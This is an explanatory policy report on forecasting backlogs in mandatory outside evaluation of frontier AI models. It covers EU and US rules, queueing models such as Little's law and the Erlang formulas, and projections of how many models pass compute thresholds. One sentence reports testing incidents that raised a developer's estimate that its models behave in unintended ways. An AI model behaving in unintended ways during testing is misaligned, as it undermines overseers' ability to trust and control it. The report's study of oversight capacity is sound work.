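# Predicting backlogs in mandatory third-party evaluation of frontier AI

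## Which AI evaluations are required, and by whom

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and most come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. In a third-party evaluation, an outside company, non-profit or government agency examines the model or the way the developer manages risk. Some laws and policies now call for such evaluations, but few organisations can carry them out.

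Conformity assessment is an older idea, from product regulation. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition in EU law, which is demonstrating whether a product, process, service or organisation fulfils specified requirements. Makers may assess some products themselves, but an outside body must assess others, and only the outside body's assessments are third-party evaluations. Many frontier evaluations are not conformity assessments, because they have no legal pass mark. The evaluator measures how well a model performs some dangerous task and leaves the decision to somebody else.

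A backlog is the set of cases that applicants have submitted and reviewers have not yet decided. Every reviewing body has one, but it becomes a problem when it keeps growing. If a body receives 12 cases a quarter and can finish only 10, its backlog grows by two each quarter, and each new case waits longer than the last. Planners in other fields use models of queues and staffing to predict this growth. Whether the same models would work for frontier AI depends first on the law, which determines who must be evaluated and what happens to developers while they wait.

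### High-risk systems and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains two sets of duties. One covers AI systems used for particular purposes, such as identifying people by their faces, and the Act classes some of these systems as high-risk. The other covers general-purpose models, which have many uses and which other companies build products on. The first set involves notified bodies, the organisations that EU member states designate to carry out conformity assessments. These bodies do not certify large language models as such.

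A system can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, where the product already needs an outside check under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It can also serve one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

Many of these high-risk systems do not need an outside assessor. Jacobs and colleagues show that providers of all Annex III uses other than biometrics assess their systems through internal control, without a notified body (an officially designated outside assessor). For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants assesses its own product. Biometrics providers may choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (technical norms that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law) or equivalent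 common specifications. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. For Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure set by the product's own law, with the AI requirements added to it.

Late standards affect any backlog both by slowing preparation and by sending notified bodies cases that could otherwise have been assessed in-house. A similar rule applies to products. A manufacturer that is normally allowed to skip the outside check by applying harmonised standards can do so only if it has also applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

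The standards are in fact late, and so is much else. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 16 months later than the original date;
- 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products, a year later than the original date.

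In the recitals, lawmakers justify the later deadline by citing the "delayed preparation of standards" and delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment frameworks. They add that keeping the old date risked significantly increasing the cost of implementation. Because lawmakers moved the deadline before the main wave of cases could arrive, anyone forecasting a backlog under a new mandate should treat the start date as uncertain.

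Several smaller provisions in the same regulation bear on how the work will arrive:

- *Systems already on the market.* The duties reach them only after a significant change in design, so the start date should not bring the whole installed base to the notified bodies at once. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 regardless.
- *Machinery.* It moves out of the Act's own procedure and into machinery law, which takes a block of cases away from AI Act notified bodies.
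- *Scope of designation.* A notified body may assess only the types of system for which a member state has designated it. Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition have separate codes, for example, so a body with spare time in one cannot necessarily take the overflow from the other.
- *Existing notified bodies.* Bodies already designated under product laws may assess high-risk AI for the time being, if the authorities have checked certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

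The interim power may lapse before the compulsory work starts. According to the recital, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the product duties begin. The operative article, however, sets only the date by which the bodies must apply.

Frontier developers can still fall under this first track. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, and the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) is in many cases responsible for that assessment before the system goes on sale. But the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays, so the system joins the same queue as everyone else's. Because the provider may not sell the system until the assessment is complete, a shortage of assessors on this track makes providers wait longer to sell.

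### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's second set of duties has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had powers to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who chaired the drafting of the relevant rules assumed that the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

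The law requires those companies to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies may show compliance by following it or by other means. Signing doesn't create a formal presumption of conformity, though providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

An appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires external evaluations of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Besides running their own tests, "Signatories will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

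The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The developer can use it only if it foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks (apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk), and no known design difference would raise the risk. A cheaper or smaller version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship that is markedly better at hacking, for example, would not. The exception thus removes routine updates from the evaluators' workload, and the evaluations that remain are the harder ones.

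The second exception, which matters more here, lets developers go without an outside evaluator if they "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts". They must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators they identified. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

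While the Code was still in draft, interface, a European technology policy think tank, argued for a rule that was stricter in one respect. It wanted third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search for an evaluator had failed. It reasoned that a firm default would give new evaluation organisations the certainty to enter the market, while the exemption would allow for how few there were. The final text keeps a search period of roughly four weeks, but as an example of an adequate search rather than a fixed minimum.

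The exception does not distinguish between having no qualified evaluators and having some who are all fully booked. On a natural reading, both count as a failure to appoint, and nothing in the exception obliges the developer to hold the model back until an evaluator is free. "Adequately qualified" is defined as having significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in model evaluation, sound information security and, where needed, a confidentiality agreement. The definition of "independent" excludes any evaluator with financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, which could rule out a small firm that relies on the developer's fees.

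Under the Code, a shortage of evaluators may not produce a visible queue, because cases that nobody can take are never queued. Waiting times would then look normal despite the shortage. The share of new models released under the second exception would be a better indicator.

The Code also requires that evaluation teams, internal or external, have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and it gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This protects evaluators from being rushed but sets no deadline for them to finish. If a developer runs a public call for 20 business days and then allows 20 more for testing, the two steps take 40 business days, or about eight weeks. A developer that starts looking for an evaluator a month before launch would in effect have to delay the launch or use the exception.

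### The United States

Federal policy is based on the White House's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

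Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", an early-access group that the government helps to select. Public release may come later. The order also says that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported in June 2026 that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for review and lacked this clause.

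The American maximum of 30 calendar days is almost the same as the EU Code's minimum of 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. The comparison is loose because the American process covers only cyber capabilities, and a narrow test may need less time. Still, the limit leaves hardly any slack. If government testers are busy with another company's model for the first ten days, the order does not let them add ten days at the end, so they would probably deliver a less thorough evaluation on time.

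The framework remains unpublished. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished it by the 1 August deadline but classified the benchmarks and thresholds and kept the rest private, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still unreleased on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the government expects to test, which is the first number needed for any forecast.

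One public limit on the framework's scope is that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen therefore do not add to the government's workload.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same view, though the two think tanks have quite different politics. The evidence is that in June the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies, apparently at the government's request. Conner reports that the government used export controls against Anthropic and that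 access returned on 1 July. These events came before the framework was complete, so they are weak evidence about how it runs, but they do show that the government has other powers to stop a release and is willing to use them. A forecaster would be wise to assume that the large American developers of closed models will nearly always take part, even if participation is legally voluntary.

The government's testing counts as third-party evaluation in the broad sense, since the NSA did not build the models, but nobody outside government checks the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. It concedes that this would add time and resources but considers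 the addition manageable, because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. However, whether a queue forms depends on how much free time those staff have.

State laws could also create demand for third-party evaluations. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, while a bipartisan federal draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks but, as enacted, does not require them to use any. The other state statutes, including New York's, still need to be checked for an audit clause. Such a clause in one large state could cover nearly every frontier developer. Until the statutes are checked, forecasts should treat state demand as unknown, not as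 zero.

| Regime | Who comes up for evaluation | Evaluator | Mandatory or voluntary | Does release wait? | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: biometrics without full use of standards; products whose own law demands an outside check | Provider of the system | Notified body | Mandatory from 2 December 2027 (biometrics) or 2 August 2028 (products) | Yes | No deadline in the AI Act for the body's decision |
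| EU AI Act: other Annex III uses | Provider of the system | The provider itself | Mandatory from 2 December 2027 | Yes, for the provider's own assessment | None |
| EU Code of Practice: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that sign the Code | Independent external evaluator, unless an exception applies | Signing is voluntary; the underlying duty to assess risk is mandatory | Only through the developer's own decision on risk; no outside approval | At least 20 business days of testing in most cases |
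| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers of covered frontier models | Federal agencies | Voluntary in law, disputed in practice | Release to trusted partners follows the access period | Up to 30 days |
| California's 2025 act | Large frontier developers | None required | Disclosure is mandatory; outside evaluation is voluntary | No | None |

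## How queueing models turn workload and capacity into waiting time

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, began with telephones. The Copenhagen Telephone Company hired the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang in 1908, according to Heyde's *Erlang, Agner Krarup*. A year later he showed that if people place calls at random, the number of calls in any interval follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of independent events. In his 1917 paper, *Solution of Some Problems in the Theory of Probabilities*, he calculated how long callers would wait at an exchange with a fixed number of lines and what share of calls the exchange would lose.

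Forecasting AI evaluations raises the same two problems, with evaluation teams in place of telephone lines. A shortage of evaluators lengthens the wait when a developer must wait for one, as with some high-risk systems in the EU. If the developer may release the model anyway, the shortage has the same effect as a lost call, because the model is released without an evaluation.

### Little's law

The most general result in the field needs very few assumptions. Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, proved that

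L = λW

where L is the average number of cases in the system, λ is the arrival rate and W is the average time a case spends there. If a body has 12 open cases on average and receives four a month, a case takes three months. The result holds however many reviewers there are and whatever order they take cases in. It also leaves the forecaster free to define the system as the queue alone or as the queue plus the cases under review, provided all three quantities use the same definition.

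Each day a case spends in the queue adds one to that day's count of open cases and one day to the case's waiting time, so the average number of open cases and the average wait both come from the same total. An outsider who knows how many cases a body has open and how many it receives per day can therefore work out the average wait without seeing any files. The same arithmetic applies to pending medical device certificates.

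The original proof assumed that the process was statistically steady. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, showed that the law also holds exactly over any finite period, even if arrivals rise and fall. But Little added that this puts its users in the "measurement business, not the forecasting business". When a backlog is growing, the measured average can be much shorter than the wait a new case faces. Suppose a body starts the year with no queue, receives six cases a month and can take on only five. By the end of December, 12 cases are waiting, and the average over the year is six. Dividing six by the arrival rate gives an average wait of one month, which is correct for the waiting that took place within the year. But a case that arrives on 31 December has 12 cases ahead of it and, at five a month, will wait 2.4 months.

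The 1961 paper allows arrivals that never join the queue to be either left out of the arrival rate or counted as having waited zero time. Models released under the EU Code of Practice's second exception would be such arrivals. If a regulator counted them as zero waits, its average wait could fall as more models went unevaluated.

### Why waits rise steeply near full utilisation

To forecast waits, a planner needs to know the evaluators' utilisation (ρ), which is the arrival rate of evaluations divided by capacity. If each evaluation takes two person-quarters of work, 30 trained evaluators can complete 15 a quarter. If 12 fall due each quarter, utilisation is 12/15, or 80%.

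The count of 30 should include only people who can do the scarce part of the work. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models teams that check AI output and defines a team's capacity as that of its scarcest layer of reviewers, often a few senior specialists, rather than its total headcount. If a body has plenty of junior testers but only two people able to sign off a biological risk assessment, its capacity for those assessments is limited to what those two can handle.

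Now take one team that finishes one evaluation a month on average. Cases arrive at random, and their lengths vary widely around the average (strictly, they follow an exponential distribution). The average time from submission to completion is then

W = τ / (1 − ρ)

where τ is the average time the team spends on an evaluation, here one month. At 80% utilisation the result is 5 months, at 90% it is 10 and at 95% it is 20. In the first case the wait takes up four of the five months and the evaluation itself takes one.

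A team with a fifth of its time free can still have a queue, because it can't store free time. If no case arrives in March, the team loses that month's capacity, and if three arrive in April, two have to wait. The less free time the team has, the longer each bunch takes to clear. Going from 80% to 90% of its time in use adds only an eighth to the workload, but it halves the free time and doubles the average time.

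Some cases also take much longer than the average. In this model, one case in 20 takes more than three times the average, which is over 15 months at 80% utilisation. Other queues can have the same long tail. Kingman (1962) proved in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic* that, under certain conditions, as utilisation nears 1, waits in any single-server queue approach the same exponential pattern. A mandate that promises most developers an answer by some date therefore needs much more slack than one that promises a good average.

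At a utilisation of 1 or more, the formula stops working. The queue has no long-run average, because it keeps growing.

### What variability adds

Real cases rarely arrive and vary in quite the way this example assumes. An approximation from Kingman's *The Single Server Queue in Heavy Traffic* (1961) covers other patterns:

wait before work starts ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × τ

The first factor measures congestion, the middle one measures variability, and the last is the average length of an evaluation. In the middle factor, cₐ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average, and cₛ is the same ratio for the lengths of evaluations. Both equal 1 in the example above, so the middle factor is 1 and the wait is 4 months at 80% utilisation.

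If every evaluation took exactly a month, cₛ would be 0 and the wait would fall to 2 months, with no extra staff. That is a fair argument for standardising the scope of evaluations. Clustered arrivals do the opposite. If developers submit models in random bunches averaging two and a half at a time, cₐ² is 4 and the approximation gives 10 months. (For one such pattern the exact answer is 11.5 months, so the approximation is serviceable but a little low.)

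Greater variability can lengthen waits even when the average task gets faster. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a manual task that takes an hour on average, with little variation, with an AI-assisted version that averages 0.85 hours but occasionally needs long rework. When one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual process and 42 minutes for the AI-assisted one. The AI-assisted process has the shorter wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. Evaluation bodies that automate routine tests could also see longer waits if a few models still need weeks of expert attention.

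Rework also adds to the load. A developer may change a model after a bad result and send it back for another evaluation. If one in five finished evaluations, including repeats, comes back for a complete repeat, each original case produces 1.25 evaluations on average. A body that would be at 80% utilisation with original cases alone is then at 100%.

Sampaio and Borschiver (2008), in *Analysis of Patent Examination Effort Distribution based on the Queuing Theory*, model patent examination as a chain of queues. The examiner reviews an application, the applicant replies and the examiner reviews it again, until the office grants or refuses the patent or the applicant withdraws the application. Every stage must stay below full utilisation, or its queue grows without limit. Part of the total time is spent waiting for applicants to reply, and hiring more examiners doesn't shorten that part. A forecast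 for AI evaluations should likewise separate the time a case spends with the evaluator from the time the evaluator spends waiting for the developer to provide access or answer questions.

### Sharing a queue between teams

Now suppose there are five teams instead of one, each able to finish one evaluation a month and each at 80% utilisation. If every team has its own queue, a case still waits 4 months on average before work starts. If all five take cases from a single queue, the average wait falls to about 0.55 months.

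The calculation uses Erlang's two formulas, which Technion's *Erlang B/C/A in the QED Regime* (2002), a set of teaching notes, sets out together. Let N be the number of teams and a the average number that would be busy if no case ever had to wait, here 5 and 4. Erlang B gives the chance that a new case finds every team busy when cases can't queue:

B = (a^N / N!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^N / N!)

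With these numbers B is 0.199. Erlang C gives the chance that a new case has to wait when cases can queue:

C = B / ((1 − ρ) + ρB)

Here, C is 0.554. The average wait is C divided by the spare capacity, which is five evaluations a month minus the four that arrive. A shared queue shortens waits because it avoids having one team idle while cases pile up at another, which can happen with separate queues.

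| Teams sharing one queue (all at 80% utilisation) | Average wait before work starts | Share of cases missed if none can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 months | 44% |
| 2 | 1.8 months | 33% |
| 3 | 1.1 months | 27% |
| 5 | 0.55 months | 20% |

Most of the gain comes early, so even two interchangeable evaluators are far better than two that each serve their own clients.

The benefit of pooling evaluators depends on their being interchangeable. Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, proved that combining telephone systems helps, but only where call lengths have the same distribution in each system. Combining systems with different call lengths may do harm. Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) likewise describe the benefit as proven for identical servers and customers with similar needs. Mandelbaum and Reiman, in *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, found that merging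 specialists into one flexible team can shorten or lengthen waits, and that merging only some of them can make a stable system unstable.

This could happen with AI evaluations. For example, one team might run quick tests lasting three days on average while another does audits lasting two months, both at 80% utilisation. With separate queues, a quick test waits about 12 days and an audit waits eight months. If the two teams share one queue and take cases in order of arrival, everyone waits nearly two months. Audits then wait much less, but quick tests are 20 times as numerous, so the average wait across all cases more than doubles. A priority rule that favours short cases would reverse much of that increase.

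Other barriers are specific to AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes a field where most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user would have, and a select few get early or privileged access. Developers typically grant this deeper access through custom, confidential contracts. An evaluator who has a contract with one company and a free month may not be able to use that month to evaluate a competitor's model, because negotiating access could take the whole month.

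Requirements for expertise, independence and security clearance divide the pool of evaluators further. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who between them understand AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and they suggest consortia and subcontracting where one organisation lacks the full range. A case may then need several specialists at once, and one busy specialist can delay it. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit roles, which make audits more trustworthy but keep evaluators off the cases they know best. In the United States, part of the government's testing process is classified, so staff without a security clearance can't help with that part.

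For these reasons, five AI evaluation teams will usually perform worse than the last row of the table and better than the first. A forecaster should list which teams can evaluate which developers' models for which risks, and count the teams available for each combination. If only one or two teams can evaluate a company's models for biological risk, the forecast for that company should use the top half of the table, even if the country has twenty evaluation firms.

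### When more cases arrive than evaluators can finish

Above full utilisation, forecasting gets easier in one respect, because randomness matters less than plain arithmetic. *AI Space Physics* (2026), a work on institutions that include AI systems, uses the standard equation to describe a review backlog:

next backlog = max(0, current backlog + arrivals − capacity)

If demand on the same five teams rises from four evaluations a month to six, it exceeds their capacity of five, and the backlog grows by one a month. After a year, 12 cases are waiting and a new one waits 2.4 months; after two years, both figures have doubled. This equation uses averages, so it gives no backlog at four cases a month. The Erlang C formula gives a short wait at that level of demand, so the equation is best used as a lower bound.

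The equation also gives the recovery time. If demand drops back to four a month after the first year, the teams clear one waiting case a month and need another year to catch up. If it drops only to 4.75, they need four years. A short surge can therefore cause delays long after it ends, especially when the normal workload is close to capacity.

Hiring may not solve the problem if demand grows by a percentage each year. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing the human review of AI output, argues that hiring raises review capacity linearly at best, whereas the load can compound. Suppose the five teams can start by completing 15 evaluations a quarter, and hiring raises that number by one each quarter. If demand starts at 12 evaluations a quarter and grows by 10% each quarter, it overtakes capacity after a year and a half. Doubling the rate of hiring only delays this to just over three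 years.

It is less clear whether the argument applies to frontier models. *Flow-by-Flow* is about submissions that AI makes easy to produce, while frontier models are expensive and only a few companies can build them. Compound growth in the number of models seems less likely than growth in the number of tests each model needs.

### When release does not wait

All the waiting times above assume that a developer stays in the queue until an evaluator is free. Whoever writes the rules decides whether developers have to wait. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the Erlang C formula to the human operators who must approve an agent's riskier actions. If the operators can't keep up, it offers four remedies: add operators, change which actions need approval, block that type of action, or refuse by default. None of them lets an action through unapproved. An evaluation mandate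 built on the same principle would hold every model back until someone had examined it, so a shortage of evaluators would delay developers.

Under the Code of Practice, a developer that has searched properly for an outside evaluator and found none may release its model anyway. The American framework has a window of up to 30 days. Erlang B suits rules of this kind because it models cases that go unserved, rather than wait, when every team is busy. If the same five teams share all the cases, four cases arrive each month and none can wait, about 20% of models are released without outside evaluation. If each developer can use only one of the five teams, the share is 44%.

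The teams in the shared pool would then be busy only 64% of the time, because they never work on the missed cases. Under this rule, free time on evaluators' timesheets is therefore not evidence that supply is adequate.

Technion's notes also cover a third formula, Erlang A, for callers who hang up after waiting a while. If developers are willing to wait a random time, averaging one month, for an evaluator, the missed share falls from 20% to about 10%. Searching early could have much the same effect, since a developer that starts looking two months before launch gives evaluators more time to become free.

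If demand rises to six cases a month, Erlang B gives a missed share of 36%. Perfect scheduling would still miss one case in six, or 17%, because there is capacity for only five. The remaining 19 percentage points come from bad timing, and advance booking could prevent some of those misses.

Waiting times depend on how much evaluations vary in length, but the missed share under Erlang B depends on their length only through the average, as long as cases arrive at random. Forecasters will have little data on this variation when a mandate is new, so they may find the missed share easier to forecast than waiting times.

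Evaluators might also accept every case and do less work on each. Five teams that receive six models in a month can give each one five-sixths of the usual effort, and with ten models they can give half. The count of completed evaluations would then show no backlog. Bartolucci and Vivo show why reviewers who aren't lazy might do this. In their model, a reviewer checks an AI-written draft only if the chance of an error exceeds a threshold. The threshold equals the harm from delaying other work divided by the product of the reviewer's skill at catching errors and the harm an error would do. As the queue grows, delay does more harm and the threshold rises. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the extra congestion raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer accepts more doubtful drafts without checking them.

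That model concerns individual drafts rather than months of testing, so its figures don't apply to AI evaluations. The incentive it describes probably still applies, particularly to government testers who have a fixed window and can't decline a case.

### A field with few developers and few evaluators

Erlang modelled many callers making short calls. Frontier AI has perhaps 5 to 15 developers, a few evaluators, and evaluations that last weeks or months, so several of his assumptions need checking.

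One assumption behind the formulas is that the system has had time to settle down. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, notes that practical traffic theory assumes statistical equilibrium and so covers only stationary conditions. A telephone exchange reaches that state within hours. An evaluation team that takes a month per case, works at 80% utilisation and starts with an empty queue needs several years to get close to its long-run average wait, or decades at 95% utilisation. Waits in the first year of a mandate should therefore be shorter than the formulas predict, unless the mandate starts with a rush of cases. Short waits in that year would be poor evidence that capacity was sufficient.

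The formulas also assume that arrivals continue at the same rate however long the queue gets. With few developers this can't be true. Suppose there are ten, each with at most one model waiting or under evaluation at any time, and that together they would submit four a month if nobody ever had to wait. The average wait with five pooled teams is then about 0.1 months, or three days, instead of 0.55 months. It is shorter because developers who are already waiting don't submit anything else. The share of evaluations missed under the no-waiting rule hardly changes, at 19%. Standard formulas may therefore exaggerate delays in a small field while giving about the right number of missed evaluations. This reduction in waiting disappears if each developer submits several models at once.

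Clustered releases, by contrast, lengthen waits. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews triggered by events such as new releases and serious incidents. Competitors may well time releases in response to each other, and one security flaw could affect several companies' models. In the worst case, all ten developers launch in the same month, and the five teams evaluate one model each but do not get to the other five in time. Ten evaluations would be only 67% of the teams' capacity for the quarter, so a quarterly utilisation figure would not show the shortfall.

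Capacity is fragile when there are only a few evaluation teams, because losing one of five removes a far larger share than losing one telephone line in a thousand. If each of the five teams can finish one case a month and four cases arrive each month, utilisation is 80%. If one team then closes, or loses its independence because a developer invests in it, utilisation rises to 100% and the queue has no stable length.

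Queueing formulas are most useful for quick checks, such as whether a plan leaves enough slack. Forecasting backlogs for frontier AI requires a month-by-month simulation that specifies which teams can evaluate each developer's models and draws release dates at random, allowing some to coincide. Planners can run it thousands of times and count how often waits or missed evaluations exceed a tolerable level.

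## How many evaluations a mandate creates and how long each takes

Any such simulation starts from the workload, which is the number of evaluations due multiplied by the work each one takes. The number depends mainly on which models or companies the law covers and which events trigger an evaluation. The work depends on how deep each evaluation has to go.

### Which models a threshold covers

Developers can apply a threshold based on training computation, like the EU's, before anyone has tested the model. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass such thresholds by 2028. Their method has three steps:

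1. They project the total computation used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in the median case. This averages one estimate of 3.4 with the historical growth in training computation, 6.3, and gives the first three times as much weight.
2. They assign 40% of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
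3. They divide the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of it.

The number of models depends heavily on how much of the training total goes to the largest one. If it takes half, at most two models of that size can be trained that year, but if it takes 5%, there could be 20. Kumar and Manning ran their simulation 1,000 times, varying this share and other uncertain inputs. The table gives their medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

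| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The medians imply about 32 new models above the EU's threshold in 2026 and 48 in 2028. A regulator that hired just enough evaluators for 2026 would have a third too few in 2028. A threshold that rises with the largest model would keep the workload roughly flat, but it would exempt models from evaluation just because larger ones had appeared.

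The 90% ranges contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is limited support because Kumar and Manning fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023. Some medians were also far off. For 2021, the median was nine models near the frontier, but there were 19.

A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gives similar numbers. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and over 200 by 2030. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios range from about 10 to 80 models by the start of 2027. In those scenarios, the number of new models near the frontier in 2030 ranges from 3 to 56, which casts some doubt on the flat bottom row of the table.

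Counting existing models is also difficult. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that it thought were probably below but could not rule out. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more were expected to pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. On Kumar and Manning's medians, raising it to 10^26 would have cut the number of new models above the threshold in 2026 from 32 to 17, which could nearly halve the workload.

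A capability threshold can produce a quite different count. On Anthropic's own capability index, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper companion model, scored 167.93 and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169.12, according to Anthropic (2026). Almost any threshold that covered one model would cover both. A capability threshold would also be hard to plan for, because nobody knows a model's score until someone tests it.

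Revenue thresholds apply to companies rather than models. California's 2025 act, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The list of such companies changes slowly, which helps forecasters, but they can't tell from it how many models each company will release.

### What makes an evaluation due

The law must also say when each model or company is due for evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose checking the things that change faster more often. Governance and safety culture would get a deep review once or twice a year, while each training run, release or incident would prompt a review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of a model already in use.

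The number of evaluations each year depends on whether a rule covers only new models or requires yearly renewal for every model in service, which can be a far larger group. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, a new-model rule at the EU threshold would produce about 48 evaluations in 2028, and yearly renewal of every model released by then would produce 165. The renewal figure would be lower in practice because developers retire models quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, within about six months of its release, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a compilation of the company's notices. But OpenAI kept the model available to software developers, so a renewal rule would have to specify whether such a model is still in service.

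Updates are harder to count. In late October OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give some users shorter and less flattering answers, and in November it added healthcare configurations that let existing models search a medical index. Neither change produced a new model number. Brundage and colleagues warn that apparently modest changes, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can materially alter the risk, and that the field has no consensus on how big a change should require a new certification. Until it does, any estimate of the number of update evaluations will be close to a guess.

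Incidents can make several evaluations fall due at once. In August 2026, incidents during cybersecurity testing led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk that its models behave in unintended ways from "very low" to "low". It applied the same concern to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 when it later released them. A rule requiring reviews after incidents could similarly cover all of a developer's models, or several developers' models, with no notice. Evaluators can prepare for this only by keeping some time free.

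Rules based on public release also miss models that few people can use. In September 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Developers also use some models only internally. Including internal use would add an unknown number of evaluations, since outsiders can't count these models. It might still shorten queues, because evaluators would do some of the work before the rush at launch.

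### How often developers release models

Release dates show how much the number of evaluations depends on the definition of a new model. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record 11 model launches between December 2025 and November 2026. The notes omit Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, so 11 is a minimum.

OpenAI launched models at least nine times over the same period: GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Rosalind and GPT-6.2. Some launches included several models. GPT-5.6 had three versions, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*, and came only two months after GPT-5.5.

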